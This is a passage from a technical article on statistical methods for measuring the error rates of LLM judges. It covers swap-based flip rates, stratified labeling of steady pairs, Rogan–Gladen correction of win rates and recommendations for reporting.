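With a modest number of labels, we can measure the errors that don't produce contradictions. By the earlier identity, the error rate is f/2 + (1 − f)c, where f is the flip rate and c is the error rate on steady pairs. Each flipped pair contains exactly one error whichever answer is better, so all the labels can go to steady pairs.

Suppose a judge flips on 30% of pairs. Someone labels 100 steady pairs, chosen at random, and finds that the judge is wrong on 12. The estimated error rate is

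0.30/2 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 23.4%.

The uncertainty comes from c, and the factor of 0.70 shrinks it:

standard error = 0.70 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 2.3 percentage points.

This gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 28%. If the 100 labels had gone to pairs chosen at random from the whole set, and the error rate were the share of wrong verdicts in both orders, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Reducing that standard error to 2.3 points would take about 200 labels.

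That comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because someone with 100 random labels could also use the known flip rate. About 70 of the labels would fall on steady pairs, and estimating c from those gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. So knowing the flip rate accounts for more than half of the improvement, and labeling only steady pairs accounts for the rest.

To plan a study, we can solve the same formula for the number of labels:

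n = (1 − f)² × c(1 − c) / (standard error)².

For this judge, getting a standard error of two points takes about 130 labels, and one point takes about 520. A small sample is still useful if it contains no errors, because the 95% upper limit for c is then roughly 3/n, where n is the number of labels. If 30 labeled verdicts were all correct, the upper limit on this judge's error rate would be about 22%.

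The method depends on several assumptions:

- The judge never declares a tie, and every label favors one answer. If some labels are ties, flipped pairs need labels too, because they may not contain exactly one error.
- The error rate counts the verdicts in both orders. A user who shows each pair in only one fixed order may have a different error rate.
- The labeled pairs are a random sample of the steady ones. If several pairs come from the same question, their errors may be related, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives.
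- The labels are right. A wrong label doesn't affect the contribution from flips, but it does distort c.

The calculation also treats the flip rate as exact, which is correct for the pairs already judged in both orders. To apply the estimate to new pairs of the same kind, we must also allow for sampling error in the flip rate. With 1,000 pairs, this raises the standard error only from 2.27 to 2.34 points.

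Statisticians call this kind of design stratified sampling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly divides the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and spreads the labels across the groups. A swap test creates one group that needs no labels, because its error rate is exactly 50%. The steady pairs could then be divided further by confidence.

To find out which of two judges is better, one should label the pairs where they disagree. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those pairs can't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, and the first is right on 35 of 50 labeled disagreements. Its error rate is then lower by 20% × (0.70 − 0.30), or 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Labeling 50 random pairs instead would give a standard error of about 6.2 points. Labeled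 disagreements don't show how often either judge is wrong, because that also requires labels on pairs where they agree.

### Correcting results with a calibration set

Most current methods use labels for a different purpose. They correct the result that a judge produces, such as a system's win rate, instead of measuring how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let q₁ be the share of true wins that the judge recognizes as wins, and q₀ the share of true losses that it recognizes as losses. If the judge reports a win rate of p, the corrected win rate is

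(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a system's true win rate is 50%, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of its wins and 70% of its losses. The judge then reports a win rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, and the formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. The same figures give the judge's error rate, which is half of 10% plus half of 30%, or 20%.

In practice, q₁ and q₀ come from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons with human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge like this one and a reported rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

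The correction becomes unstable with a weak judge because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. In one test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), this divisor was about 0.44, which more than doubles any error in the numerator. The swap-based estimate doesn't divide by anything, so it works just as well for a poor judge, but it can't correct a win rate.

Prediction-powered inference, another common method, takes the judge's average over all the data and adds the average difference between labels and verdicts in the labeled sample. It can be more precise, but with very few labels it can do worse than ignoring the judge. For this reason, the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels. Prediction-powered inference also becomes biased if wins are more common in the calibration set than in the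 data being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. When the mix of pairs changes, the swap-based estimate needs a new flip rate, which is easy to measure, but it may also need new labels because c can change.

Someone who wants only a win rate might do better to use the labels alone, without a judge. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge that is equally good at recognizing wins and losses must have an error rate below about 15% for the corrected result to be more precise than the labels alone, even in the most favorable case, a system that wins half the time. The judge in the worked example has an error rate of 23.4%, which is too high. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they placed on this scale using Chatbot Arena data met the requirement either.

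### What an evaluator should report

A useful report on the judge in the worked example might read: "The judge compared 1,000 pairs in both orders, giving 2,000 verdicts, and could not declare a tie. It flipped on 300 pairs, so at least 15% of its verdicts were wrong. It was wrong on 12 of 100 randomly chosen steady pairs, which, combined with the flips, gives an estimated overall error rate of 23.4% (95% interval 19% to 28%)."

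A report should give the bound separately from the estimate based on labels, because a reader who distrusts the labelers can still accept the 15% bound as long as each pair has one better answer. If the bound includes cycles, the report should also give the number of answers per question, because the same judge will have a higher bound when it compares more answers.

Readers can tell from the number of verdicts whether a percentage refers to verdicts or pairs, but that number exaggerates the evidence, because ten judges' votes on one pair aren't ten independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench. The result was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

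Readers need to know whether the judge could declare ties, whether the researchers recorded flips as ties, and how the scoring treats a pair whose label is a tie. They also need to know who labeled the labeled pairs and how the researchers chose those pairs. The raw counts, such as 12 errors in 100 steady pairs, let readers recalculate the error rate if they measure a different flip rate on their own data.
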